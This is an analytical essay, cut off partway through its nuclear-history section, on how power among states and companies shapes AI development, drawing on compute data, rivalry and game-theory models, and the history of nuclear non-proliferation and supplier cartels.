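# How the distribution of power among states and companies shapes which AI technologies are developed

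## What it means for power to shape a technology

Historians, economists and political scientists have long disagreed about how far the distribution of power determines which technologies people develop. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of governments and companies pay for most of the work, own most of the hardware and write most of the rules. One view is that rivalry leaves states little choice, because if a technology gives an army or an economy an edge, some state will build it and the rest will have to follow. A second is that the strongest states decide, because they can sponsor a technology or deny it to everybody else. A third is that firms and investors decide, by building what they expect to sell. A fourth is that power matters much less than it seems to, because physics, mathematics and the state of knowledge leave only a few designs that work,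 and whoever is in charge ends up with the same ones.

### Timing, design, spread and use

The trajectory of AI consists of which kinds of systems developers build, the order in which they build them, who can use them, and for what purposes. Power could affect any of these, and the possible effects differ enough to need separate names.

Power's effect on when a technology arrives is the easiest to see. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945. Without a war and a government ready to pay for work on that scale, the bomb would very likely have come later. This example shows only an effect on timing, since the later bomb might have been the same.

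A stronger claim is that power decides which of several workable designs people develop and which they drop. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, although engineers have built other kinds that work. The AI equivalent would be money going into very large general-purpose language models when it could have gone into small specialised systems or another method of machine learning.

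Spread concerns who can get a technology once it exists. A company can publish a model for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. Use concerns what people do with the technology. Reactors based on the same physics power submarines and cities, and the same language model can write software or help an army plan a strike.

Arguments about technology and power often confuse changing when a technology is developed with changing which technology is developed. If a government sets a rival's programme back by two years, and the rival then builds exactly what it would have built anyway, the government has changed only the timing. But delaying one design may give a competing design an early lead, which sometimes makes it so much cheaper or better understood that other designs cannot displace it. Economists call this lock-in, and it is probably the most likely way for a temporary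 advantage in power to change a technology permanently.

### Power among states, among firms, and between the two

The distribution of power is the way military, economic and technical means divide among states, among firms, and between states and firms.

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers among states: a unipolar world has one, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has more. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes AI as currently bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to make it multipolar through strength in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal is doubtful, because they may fall further behind if models keep needing huge amounts of electricity, computing power and capital.

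The distribution of power among companies depends on how many can build the best models or supply the essential parts, and on how secure their positions are. One dominant state might contain a single dominant company or five evenly matched ones, and the two situations could lead to quite different technologies.

The balance between governments and firms is the hardest to measure, because you cannot tell from a company's nationality who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies with head offices in Switzerland have links to nine of those positions, while production on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam's own firms have a link to one position, but its territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors. A government has different options in the two cases,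 and neither connection establishes control by itself, according to Liu and Turobov. So anyone who says that "the United States" holds most of the world's AI is partly describing the property of companies that may or may not do what the US government wants. Segal describes a different situation in China, where technology firms and the state do not always want the same things but the Communist Party is plainly in command.

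### Funding, restricting and deploying

States and companies exert power over a technology mainly by paying for it, obstructing it, or using it.

AI funding now comes overwhelmingly from private sources. Segal points out that public money drove American nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet. In the 2025 fiscal year, by contrast, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development, while US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the government figure excludes military work and the private one covers more than research, but only a very large correction would close a gap of about thirty to one.

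States can restrict access to a technology through export controls, which make it illegal to send certain goods, software or services abroad without a licence. The United States applies such controls to the advanced chips that Chinese AI companies want. Firms also restrict access when they keep a model to themselves or refuse a customer.

Buyers and users exercise power over a technology through its deployment. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk, at a time when, Segal notes, Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. The dispute concerned how the buyer could use a finished product, not how to build it, so deployment needs its own heading.

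### What goes into AI and into nuclear technology

A current AI model is physically a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers over an enormous number of examples until the model performs well. Anyone who has the list and enough processing capacity, known as compute, can then run the model. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes compute as a critical input to the development, training and deployment of AI, so a shortage hinders all three.

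Compute comes from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Each chip package contains a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats the processor, the memory and the packaging as separate constraints on supply. Companies install the finished chips by the thousand in data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of measurement. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's designs supply over 60% of it, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain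 with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny it to others.

Weights, by contrast, are very expensive to produce and almost free to copy. In the summer of 2026, a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from a public sharing platform and ran them on their own cloud servers. They also warned that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Copying the model cost almost nothing, but running it still took scarce hardware, as CAISI's servers held some of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

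Nuclear technology depends on fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment, now done mostly in centrifuges, raises the proportion to between 3% and 5% for an ordinary power reactor and to around 90% for a weapon, and the same kind of centrifuge can do both. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and reprocessing, a chemical treatment of the spent fuel, separates out the plutonium for new fuel or for bombs. A civilian programme therefore comes closest to a military one at its enrichment and reprocessing plants, and governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons watch those plants most closely. AI, like nuclear technology, is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

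### Who leads in December 2026

The United States leads, by a very wide margin in hardware and by something like half a year in models.

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was still rising in the first half of 2026, when it reached 78% of new capacity, according to a Taiwanese news report based on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker types. The estimates rely on customs records, which are presumably less reliable for China than for other countries because of smuggling, but smuggling would have to be vast to reverse a ratio of seven to one. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and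 Anthropic combined.

The gap in models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which merges many tests of ability into one score, every model at the frontier (the highest level of general capability at a given time) has been American since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI's tests give similar results. In April 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as a model OpenAI had released the previous December. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at attacking and defending computer systems, lags by six to seven months on that skill, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons cover only released models, not those the companies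 keep in-house.

Some observers see almost no gap between American and Chinese models. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The best American model led by 2.7% in March, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. The disagreement is partly over which tests to count and partly, I suspect, a result of expressing the gap as a percentage.

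On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That is a rise of only 15% over a period in which AI changed a great deal. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points, or about 5%, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points, and it is more useful for questions of power because it measures how long the leader goes unmatched.

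The lead among companies changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Ownership of AI chips, however, has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that does not capture every owner. Among states, AI looks close to unipolar when measured by compute and bipolar when measured by models, while several companies compete for the lead within the United States.

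### Why nuclear history is the usual comparison

Writers have compared AI to fire, electricity, aviation and the internet, but when the subject is danger or world politics, they tend to compare it to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works give similar reasons for the comparison: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, are dual-use, matter to the strategic position of states, and could do harm on a global scale.

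Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the years around 1945, when scientists and statesmen first tried to control atomic energy and mostly failed. A larger strategic literature borrows from deterrence theory. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers would hold back from a bid for superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Even in this literature, scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Other works examine whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and usually conclude that a direct copy would fail. The newest group covers the regulation of nuclear power stations, whose operators must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

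Critics object that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the analogy to help. Hatz replies that much of its value does not depend on similarity. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic competition, warnings about what went wrong, and a precedent that makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once discussed bolder ones. Learning that a nuclear policy does not suit AI is also useful. The argument is fair, but her sample favours it. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations, so people who found little to learn from the analogy were less likely to be included.

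Her 43 works also address how to govern a technology, which is a different question from what shaped it. The contrasts are as useful as the similarities for answering the second question.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main developer | Governments, from the wartime bomb project onwards | Private companies, with governments as customers and regulators |
| Scarce input | Fissile material, and the plants that enrich or reprocess it | Advanced chips, nearly all from one manufacturer |
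| Ease of copying | Low: knowledge leaks, but every bomb or reactor needs its own material | High for weights, low for the data centres that train and run models |
| Range of uses | Narrow: mainly weapons, electricity, ship propulsion and medicine | Very wide, across most of the economy |
| Ease of verification | Fairly good: inspectors can measure and account for material | Poor for software, better for chips and data centres |

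The developer row allows something close to a natural comparison. If states steer technology in all circumstances, their influence should be visible even in AI, which companies build.

Opinion has shifted on whether computing power is scarce enough to control. *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), held that AI lacks the chokepoints on which nuclear non-proliferation relies, and that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. That now looks wrong for the most capable systems, which depend heavily on TSMC, though it is more plausible for models that already exist. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that the release of trained weights has no real nuclear counterpart. The researchers she cites also disagree about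 verification. Most think AI software is very hard to monitor, but Baker argues that the difficulty could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

### What would people have built if power had lain elsewhere?

To say that power shaped a technology is to say that the technology would have been different if others had held that power. For example, someone who says that the United States determined the design of the nuclear reactor, or that venture capital gave us the chatbot, implies that other people in charge would have produced something different. Such a claim is worth testing only if it specifies who would have held the power instead, how they would have used it, and whether the result would have differed in timing, design, spread or use.

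The four scenarios that Pavel and colleagues put to a group of experts show how easily a discussion of power can leave out specifics about the technology. In the first, American companies stay ahead with little interference. In the second, the US government takes over AI development, as it once did with nuclear weapons. In the third, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, and the fourth has an international consortium of governments and firms. The scenarios differ a good deal in who benefits, who feels threatened and how fast things move, but very little in the kind of AI that anyone builds. Perhaps the technology would be much the same in all four, but Pavel and colleagues assume this more than they show it.

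History happens only once, so the effect of power on a technology cannot be tested directly. Hatz reports Ord's observation that the past offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's that the early nuclear era is a sample of one. Parallel programmes are probably the best indirect evidence. If two states work on the same problem under different conditions and arrive at different designs, power is a plausible explanation; if they arrive at the same design, the technology itself is. The second inference fails if one state copied the other. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely resembled an American one, but Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project, so the resemblance is weak evidence that physics required that design.

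Sudden shifts in power can also provide evidence of its influence on technology. A war, a new law or an embargo changes who can fund or forbid research, and if power matters, research should change direction afterwards and not before. Archives can help too, when they show that a sponsor rejected a workable alternative for reasons of strategy, money or prestige. Rejecting a design because it failed in testing is not evidence of this influence. Many of the relevant records are open for nuclear technology, but most of those for AI are held by private companies, so claims about why a laboratory dropped one line of research for another deserve more caution.

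American and Chinese developers have very unequal amounts of compute and answer to very different governments, yet they have built the same kind of system, the large language model, about half a year apart. This is only weak evidence that AI would develop the same way whoever held power, because the two programmes are hardly more independent than the American and Soviet atomic bomb projects were. Researchers in each country read the other's papers, Chinese companies have trained models on American chips, and anyone can study an open-weight model.

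## The view that rivalry leaves little choice

The United States and China have built the same kind of AI about half a year apart, and one explanation is that rivalry left neither much choice. A government may adopt a technology it intensely dislikes because it fears losing ground to a rival that has it. On this view, the wishes of any one government or company explain little about which technologies last, much as the wishes of a single wheat farmer explain little about the price of wheat.

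### How competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this thesis military-economic adaptationism. It holds that societies differ in their tools and institutions, often for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as religion, accident or the interests of whoever is in charge. When these societies compete in war and trade, some of their differences affect how well they do. A society that falls behind may lose territory, wealth or independence, or it may copy the leaders before that happens. Both outcomes remove the weaker arrangement, so over time, without anyone having to intend it, the survivors come to resemble each other in whatever affects military and economic strength.

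Japan went through most of this sequence. Under the Tokugawa shoguns it faced few foreign threats, and its firearms barely developed for two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, this lag became dangerous. After 1868 the Meiji government imported railways, telegraphs, conscription and a modern navy, and in 1895 Japan defeated Qing China. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state when China failed. Foreign pressure cannot fully explain the difference, because both countries faced it. China's failure is still consistent with Dafoe's thesis, which predicts that states that do not adapt will suffer, as China did heavily, but does not predict which states those will be.

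Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who founded the neorealist school of international relations, made a related argument in 1979. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself, and it is sensible to imitate what works for the strongest. Rival states therefore end up with similar weapons and similarly organised armies. In Waltz's account, fear of conquest is enough to drive this imitation, even if conquest is rare. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, quote Stalin in 1931 telling his country that it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

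Michael Horowitz, whose work Milner and Solstad summarise, argues that how widely states imitate a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Very few states could pay to train a frontier model, however threatened they felt, but almost any state can download an open-weight one.

Dafoe limits the thesis mainly to large scales of analysis. A historian who compares whole societies over several centuries will find that nearly all of them ended up with rifles and railways, while one who studies a single invention closely will find quarrelling engineers, stubborn patrons and abandoned alternatives. Both can be right, because selection needs time and many competitors, and may have hardly any effect over a few years in one laboratory. Dafoe also treats military and economic competition as one of several environments that select technologies. Where law, taste or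 bargaining between interest groups selects them instead, people's preferences have much more influence on the result.

The competition must also be severe, and the technology must provide an advantage that a society cannot get otherwise. If two designs make a state equally strong, rivalry gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Open rivalry over AI is only about a decade old, and no state has yet fallen because it lacked AI. On Dafoe's own terms, the thesis supports a forecast that all the great powers will eventually have capable AI, but gives much weaker grounds for saying that this AI had to be a large language model.

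### Does the thesis explain only the survivors?

An evolutionary argument of this kind can easily become circular. If the "fittest" technology is defined as the one that survived, the thesis fits any outcome. Had airships beaten aeroplanes, its proponents could say that competition had selected airships. To avoid this, researchers have to measure competition separately from the technologies that won and make a prediction that could turn out false.

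Milner and Solstad do this for the years 1820 to 2008. They start with each state's share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. From these shares they calculate how concentrated power was in each year:

concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Here sᵢ is the share held by state i, and n is the number of states. The index is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when a single state holds everything. Milner and Solstad compare the index with how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors.

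One model predicts that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated, because of how rivalry affects domestic politics. New technology usually threatens established firms, which lobby the government to block it. In the model, a dispute between two countries escalates only if they are closely matched, because otherwise the weaker one backs down. When power is spread evenly, close matches are common, so governments have more to gain from being technologically strong. The threatened firms would also suffer if their country lost, so they resist less.

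The prediction held. When concentration fell by one standard deviation from its average, the expected growth in technology use per person rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Concentration alone accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, depending on the measure. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption. In a case study of Sweden's first railways, policymakers changed course because they were worried about growing international competition.

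This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, though it supports less than the full thesis. Concentration peaked after major wars, so two centuries of data contain only a few large swings, and the after-effects of those wars may explain some of the pattern. Milner and Solstad control for war in the previous year, which would not capture a decade of reconstruction. They show that rivalry affects how fast existing technologies spread, but they do not test whether it affects which technologies people invent. They also think their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make chips. Mark Zachary Taylor, whom they cite, argues that governments promote invention too when they fear foreign threats more than opposition at home.

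### A race that neither side wants

Rivalry can also push two developers into a result that both dislike. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. A developer that races alone gains a lead worth 6, and its rival loses 6. Racing also means skipping safety work, so each developer that races adds a 10% chance of an accident in which both would lose 20. Each racer therefore adds an expected loss of 2 for both developers. If both race, neither gets a lead and each can expect to lose 4. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

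| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: −8 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 against 0). If B races, A again does better by racing (−4 against −8). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −4, which is worse for each than the 0 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

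In this game, a developer races only when the lead is worth more to it than the loss it expects from the accident risk it adds, so the dilemma depends on the size of the lead. If a lead is worth only 1, a developer that races alone gains 1 but loses an expected 2 from the added risk, so both hold back without any agreement. Holding back is also the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the lead is worth 6 but each side would lose 80 in an accident, because each racer then adds an expected loss of 8 to both sides.

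Observation helps if a developer can respond to what it sees. Suppose that A holds back unless it catches B racing, in which case A races too. B gets 4 if A misses the move and −4 if A catches it in time, so racing is no longer worthwhile for B once A's chance of catching it exceeds 50%. If the lead were worth 18 instead of 4, that chance would have to exceed 80%. The more valuable the lead, the closer to perfect the monitoring has to be, which is one reason negotiated limits between states are difficult. Good monitoring does not guarantee restraint, because a developer that expects its rival to race regardless still does best by racing.

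Much of the disagreement over whether to race towards advanced AI is about these quantities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research, after which any lead would keep growing. The prize is enormous because a lead of a few months could become overwhelming military superiority. These experts also assume that whoever builds the system can control it. Under the "extinction doctrine", progress is just as fast but the developers lose control, causing an enormous accident that destroys the winner too. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI does much of the work that people do now, but the lead is worth much less because no state gains the power to overwhelm the others.

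All three groups could accept the same game and still disagree about what to do. Two governments could also race because both overestimate the benefits of winning, in which case the pressure on them would come from a shared mistake. The players choose only between speed and caution, never between two kinds of AI, so the game explains why they rush much better than why they develop particular technologies.

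### The race with China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies have used the argument from rivalry openly and often. Announcing a hearing on AI in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collects many such statements and calls the trade-off behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope of a lasting lead.

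President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. That March, according to Abiri, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems quickly.

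Abiri sees something similar in China, but concedes that the evidence is more circumstantial because officials deliberate in private. Xi Jinping has told the Politburo that AI is a strategic technology whose core components China must master. When Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general requirement for a licence before release.

These statements show that the argument is popular, not that it is true. Companies that would profit from lighter regulation have a reason to mention China whether or not China is catching up. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a similar argument about a social network, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Governments also do not always act on the argument. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become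 law. The Chinese rules of 2023 kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and a duty to respect "core socialist values". Those requirements presumably slow Chinese firms down, so the Party evidently felt free to put political control ahead of some speed.

Abiri argues that giving up oversight to stay ahead fails even as a security policy, because leads in AI do not last, well-designed rules barely slow development, and weak oversight makes a country less safe. The point about leads is the strongest. Abiri's main evidence for it is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but the lag in months is better evidence. A seven-month lead seems too small to justify giving up oversight permanently, unless a short lead can grow into a decisive one. The claim that rules barely slow development is weaker, since much of the research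 Abiri cites for it is about environmental regulation.

### A withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct is more informative than the speeches, because the company gave up a restraint it had imposed on itself. It published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

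Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that closely matches the game: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are doing the same, much as A holds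 back only while it sees B holding back.

This is probably the best AI evidence for the rivalry view, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to competition it expected. Waltz would find that unsurprising, but a company with commercial reasons to keep going may be quick to expect the worst. Second, most of Anthropic's closest competitors are American. The US government could bind those companies by law, and Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies oversee every frontier developer. Much of the pressure on Anthropic therefore comes from a race that the US government could slow down, although it has no authority over foreign competitors.

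A company could show that it has more freedom than the rivalry view implies by pausing development unilaterally, but only if the pause were long enough to weaken its competitive position. A leading American developer could stop for two weeks and lose very little of its seven-month lead over Chinese models, though it would risk more against other American companies, which follow much more closely. Pauses this short are consistent with the rivalry view. A six-month pause would be much harder to reconcile with it, as would one that continued while a competitor released a better model.

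## The view that the strongest states decide what spreads

Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one, South Africa, gave them up. If competition pushed every state to adopt whatever made the strongest states strong, dozens would have them by now. One explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union, having built the bomb themselves, kept most other countries from getting it. On this view, rivalry explains why states want a technology, but the great powers largely decide which of them can have it.

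### Buyers, suppliers and thwarters

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons through the dealings of three groups of states. Suppliers export reactors, nuclear materials, expertise, and the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can produce the material for a weapon. The paper focuses on buyers that want either a bomb or to be "hedgers", states that could build one at short notice but have no dedicated weapons programme. The great powers are the "thwarters", which try to regulate what suppliers sell.

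An unregulated market in nuclear technology favours the buyers. Suppliers such as France and Canada compete for the same contracts, so each tries to improve its offer. A supplier may cut the price, which leaves the buyer with more money for weapons work. It may offer a larger reactor, which produces more spent fuel from which the buyer can extract plutonium. Or it may ask fewer questions about what the buyer does with the technology.

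Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with the formula for combinations, n! ÷ (r!(n − r)!), where n is the number of suppliers and r is the number that the buyer makes compete at once. If four compete at a time, the buyer can form 210 groups from ten suppliers but only five groups from five. No government would hold 210 auctions, and Gheorghe acknowledges that a buyer may be able to manage only a few sellers. But every seller knows that the buyer has alternatives, even when the buyer is negotiating with no one else.

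The great powers respond by organising suppliers into a cartel. Its members refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that have none. They still sell reactors, because a reactor alone does not give its owner usable bomb material, but they insist on safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that would reveal any diversion to weapons. The strictest kind, full-scope safeguards, covers every nuclear facility in the buying country, including those it built itself. Any member can block a sale. Gheorghe thinks sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally work badly without a cartel, since a determined buyer can go back to the market and start again.

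The success of a cartel depends on how many great powers there are and how hostile they are to each other. A single great power has no equal to negotiate with and can put pressure on every supplier. Two great powers can each discipline the suppliers in their own camp. With three or more, agreement is harder, and each is tempted to leave the others to put pressure on suppliers. When there are two or more great powers, intense rivalry makes cooperation less likely, because one may benefit from undermining a rival's efforts.

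| Distribution of power and rivalry | Regulation of the market | Predicted spread of nuclear weapons | Period, according to Gheorghe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, intense rivalry | Very weak | Sharp increase | Her forecast for the coming years |
| Bipolar, intense rivalry | Weak | Steep growth | 1945–74 |
| Multipolar, mild rivalry | Limited | Moderate increase | None |
| Bipolar, mild rivalry | Strong | Slowdown | 1975–90 |
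| Unipolar | Very strong | Levelling off | 1991–2014 |

In this ranking, rivalry between great powers matters more than how many there are, so several powers that get along tolerably regulate the market better than two bitter enemies.

### Why the superpowers gave reactors away

Both superpowers first tried to keep nuclear technology to themselves. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted cooperation even with Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the first bombs, and Moscow discouraged nuclear work among its Eastern European allies. In December 1953 President Eisenhower reversed the American policy with Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they renounced the bomb. The Soviet Union soon launched a similar programme.

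Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, trace this reversal to each superpower's position as head of a bloc of weaker states. They describe three ways one bloc can affect the other. In competitive shaming, one leader damages the other's standing among its followers. Soviet shaming, they argue, prompted Atoms for Peace, which Washington hoped would strengthen its allies' loyalty and attract new allies. In outbidding, a leader tries to offer more than its rival, as Moscow did with its own programme. Finally, the two leaders can cooperate when both are at risk. Shared nuclear technology threatened each superpower's dominance over its followers, so in 1957 the superpowers founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to put safeguards on it.

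Gheorghe gives more weight to other sellers. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew how to build reactors and had few qualms about exporting them, so the superpowers entered the market to influence what buyers got. If the superpowers were competing for loyalty, a lone superpower could have kept its secrets, but on Gheorghe's account it would still have had to join the market or force the other sellers out. Colgan and Miller present their history only as a test of whether the argument is plausible, and both motives seem to have shaped American dealings with India.

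Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, skilfully exploited this competition. In July 1955, while American officials were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow. India then neither confirmed nor denied reaching a deal there. Indian officials also told Western suppliers just enough about each other's offers to worry them. One British official complained in 1951 that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". Four years later, Britain gave India the design of its first research reactor, which was better than the one France had offered and came on better terms.

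Canada sold India another reactor, CIRUS, in a deal completed in 1956, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. An American firm helped design a reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a licence. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium made with the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. Gheorghe attributes India's desire for a bomb mainly to China's nuclear test in 1964, not to the imports. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted India to have a bomb, but both tried to sell it nuclear technology because each feared that the other would do too little to prevent an Indian weapon.

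The IAEA could do little about this. The Soviet Union and its allies would not open their own facilities to inspectors, and India insisted on looser agreements with individual suppliers.

### From a treaty to a cartel

By the late 1960s relations between the superpowers had improved, and their attempt to control the market by joining it had plainly failed. Their next attempt was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the IAEA would check that they kept their promise. In return they would get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. An informal group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, began working out which technologies were most dangerous to export. India refused to sign the treaty.

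India's test showed that a country could stay outside the treaty and still buy much of what it needed for a bomb. West Germany, Italy and China had meanwhile become sellers too, and France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the cartel at the centre of Gheorghe's theory. France and West Germany joined under pressure from both. Under the guidelines of January 1976, members were not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them, and any sale that went ahead would bring intrusive inspections. After the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had received foreign help, the United States persuaded the members to ban such sales and to demand full-scope safeguards on new exports.

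The cartel obstructed South Korea almost at once. In 1969 the Nixon administration told its allies to do more for their own defence. This alarmed President Park Chung-hee, who decided that his country needed at least the option of a bomb. He sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. US intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. The United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer in exchange for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop funding the ones it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and by 1981 it had given up its attempt to become a hedger.

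Gheorghe treats this as an example of great powers working together, but the Soviet Union hardly appears in it. The United States pressured three of its own allies, one of which depended on it for protection. The case is good evidence that a great power can control technology within its own bloc, but much weaker evidence that it needs its rival's help to do so.

Romania held out for longer. Its prime minister told Soviet leaders in 1967 that the country was not planning to build nuclear weapons because it could not, and added: "If it could, it probably would." The Soviet Union offered a light-water reactor if Romania imported Soviet fuel and returned it once spent, which would have given Moscow a good deal of control. Romania bargained with Western suppliers instead. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!", and Romania agreed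 to buy five Canadian reactors of a type that produces more plutonium. In 1978 it bought hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel, from a French firm. The firm charged less than its American competitor and accepted less intrusive inspections.

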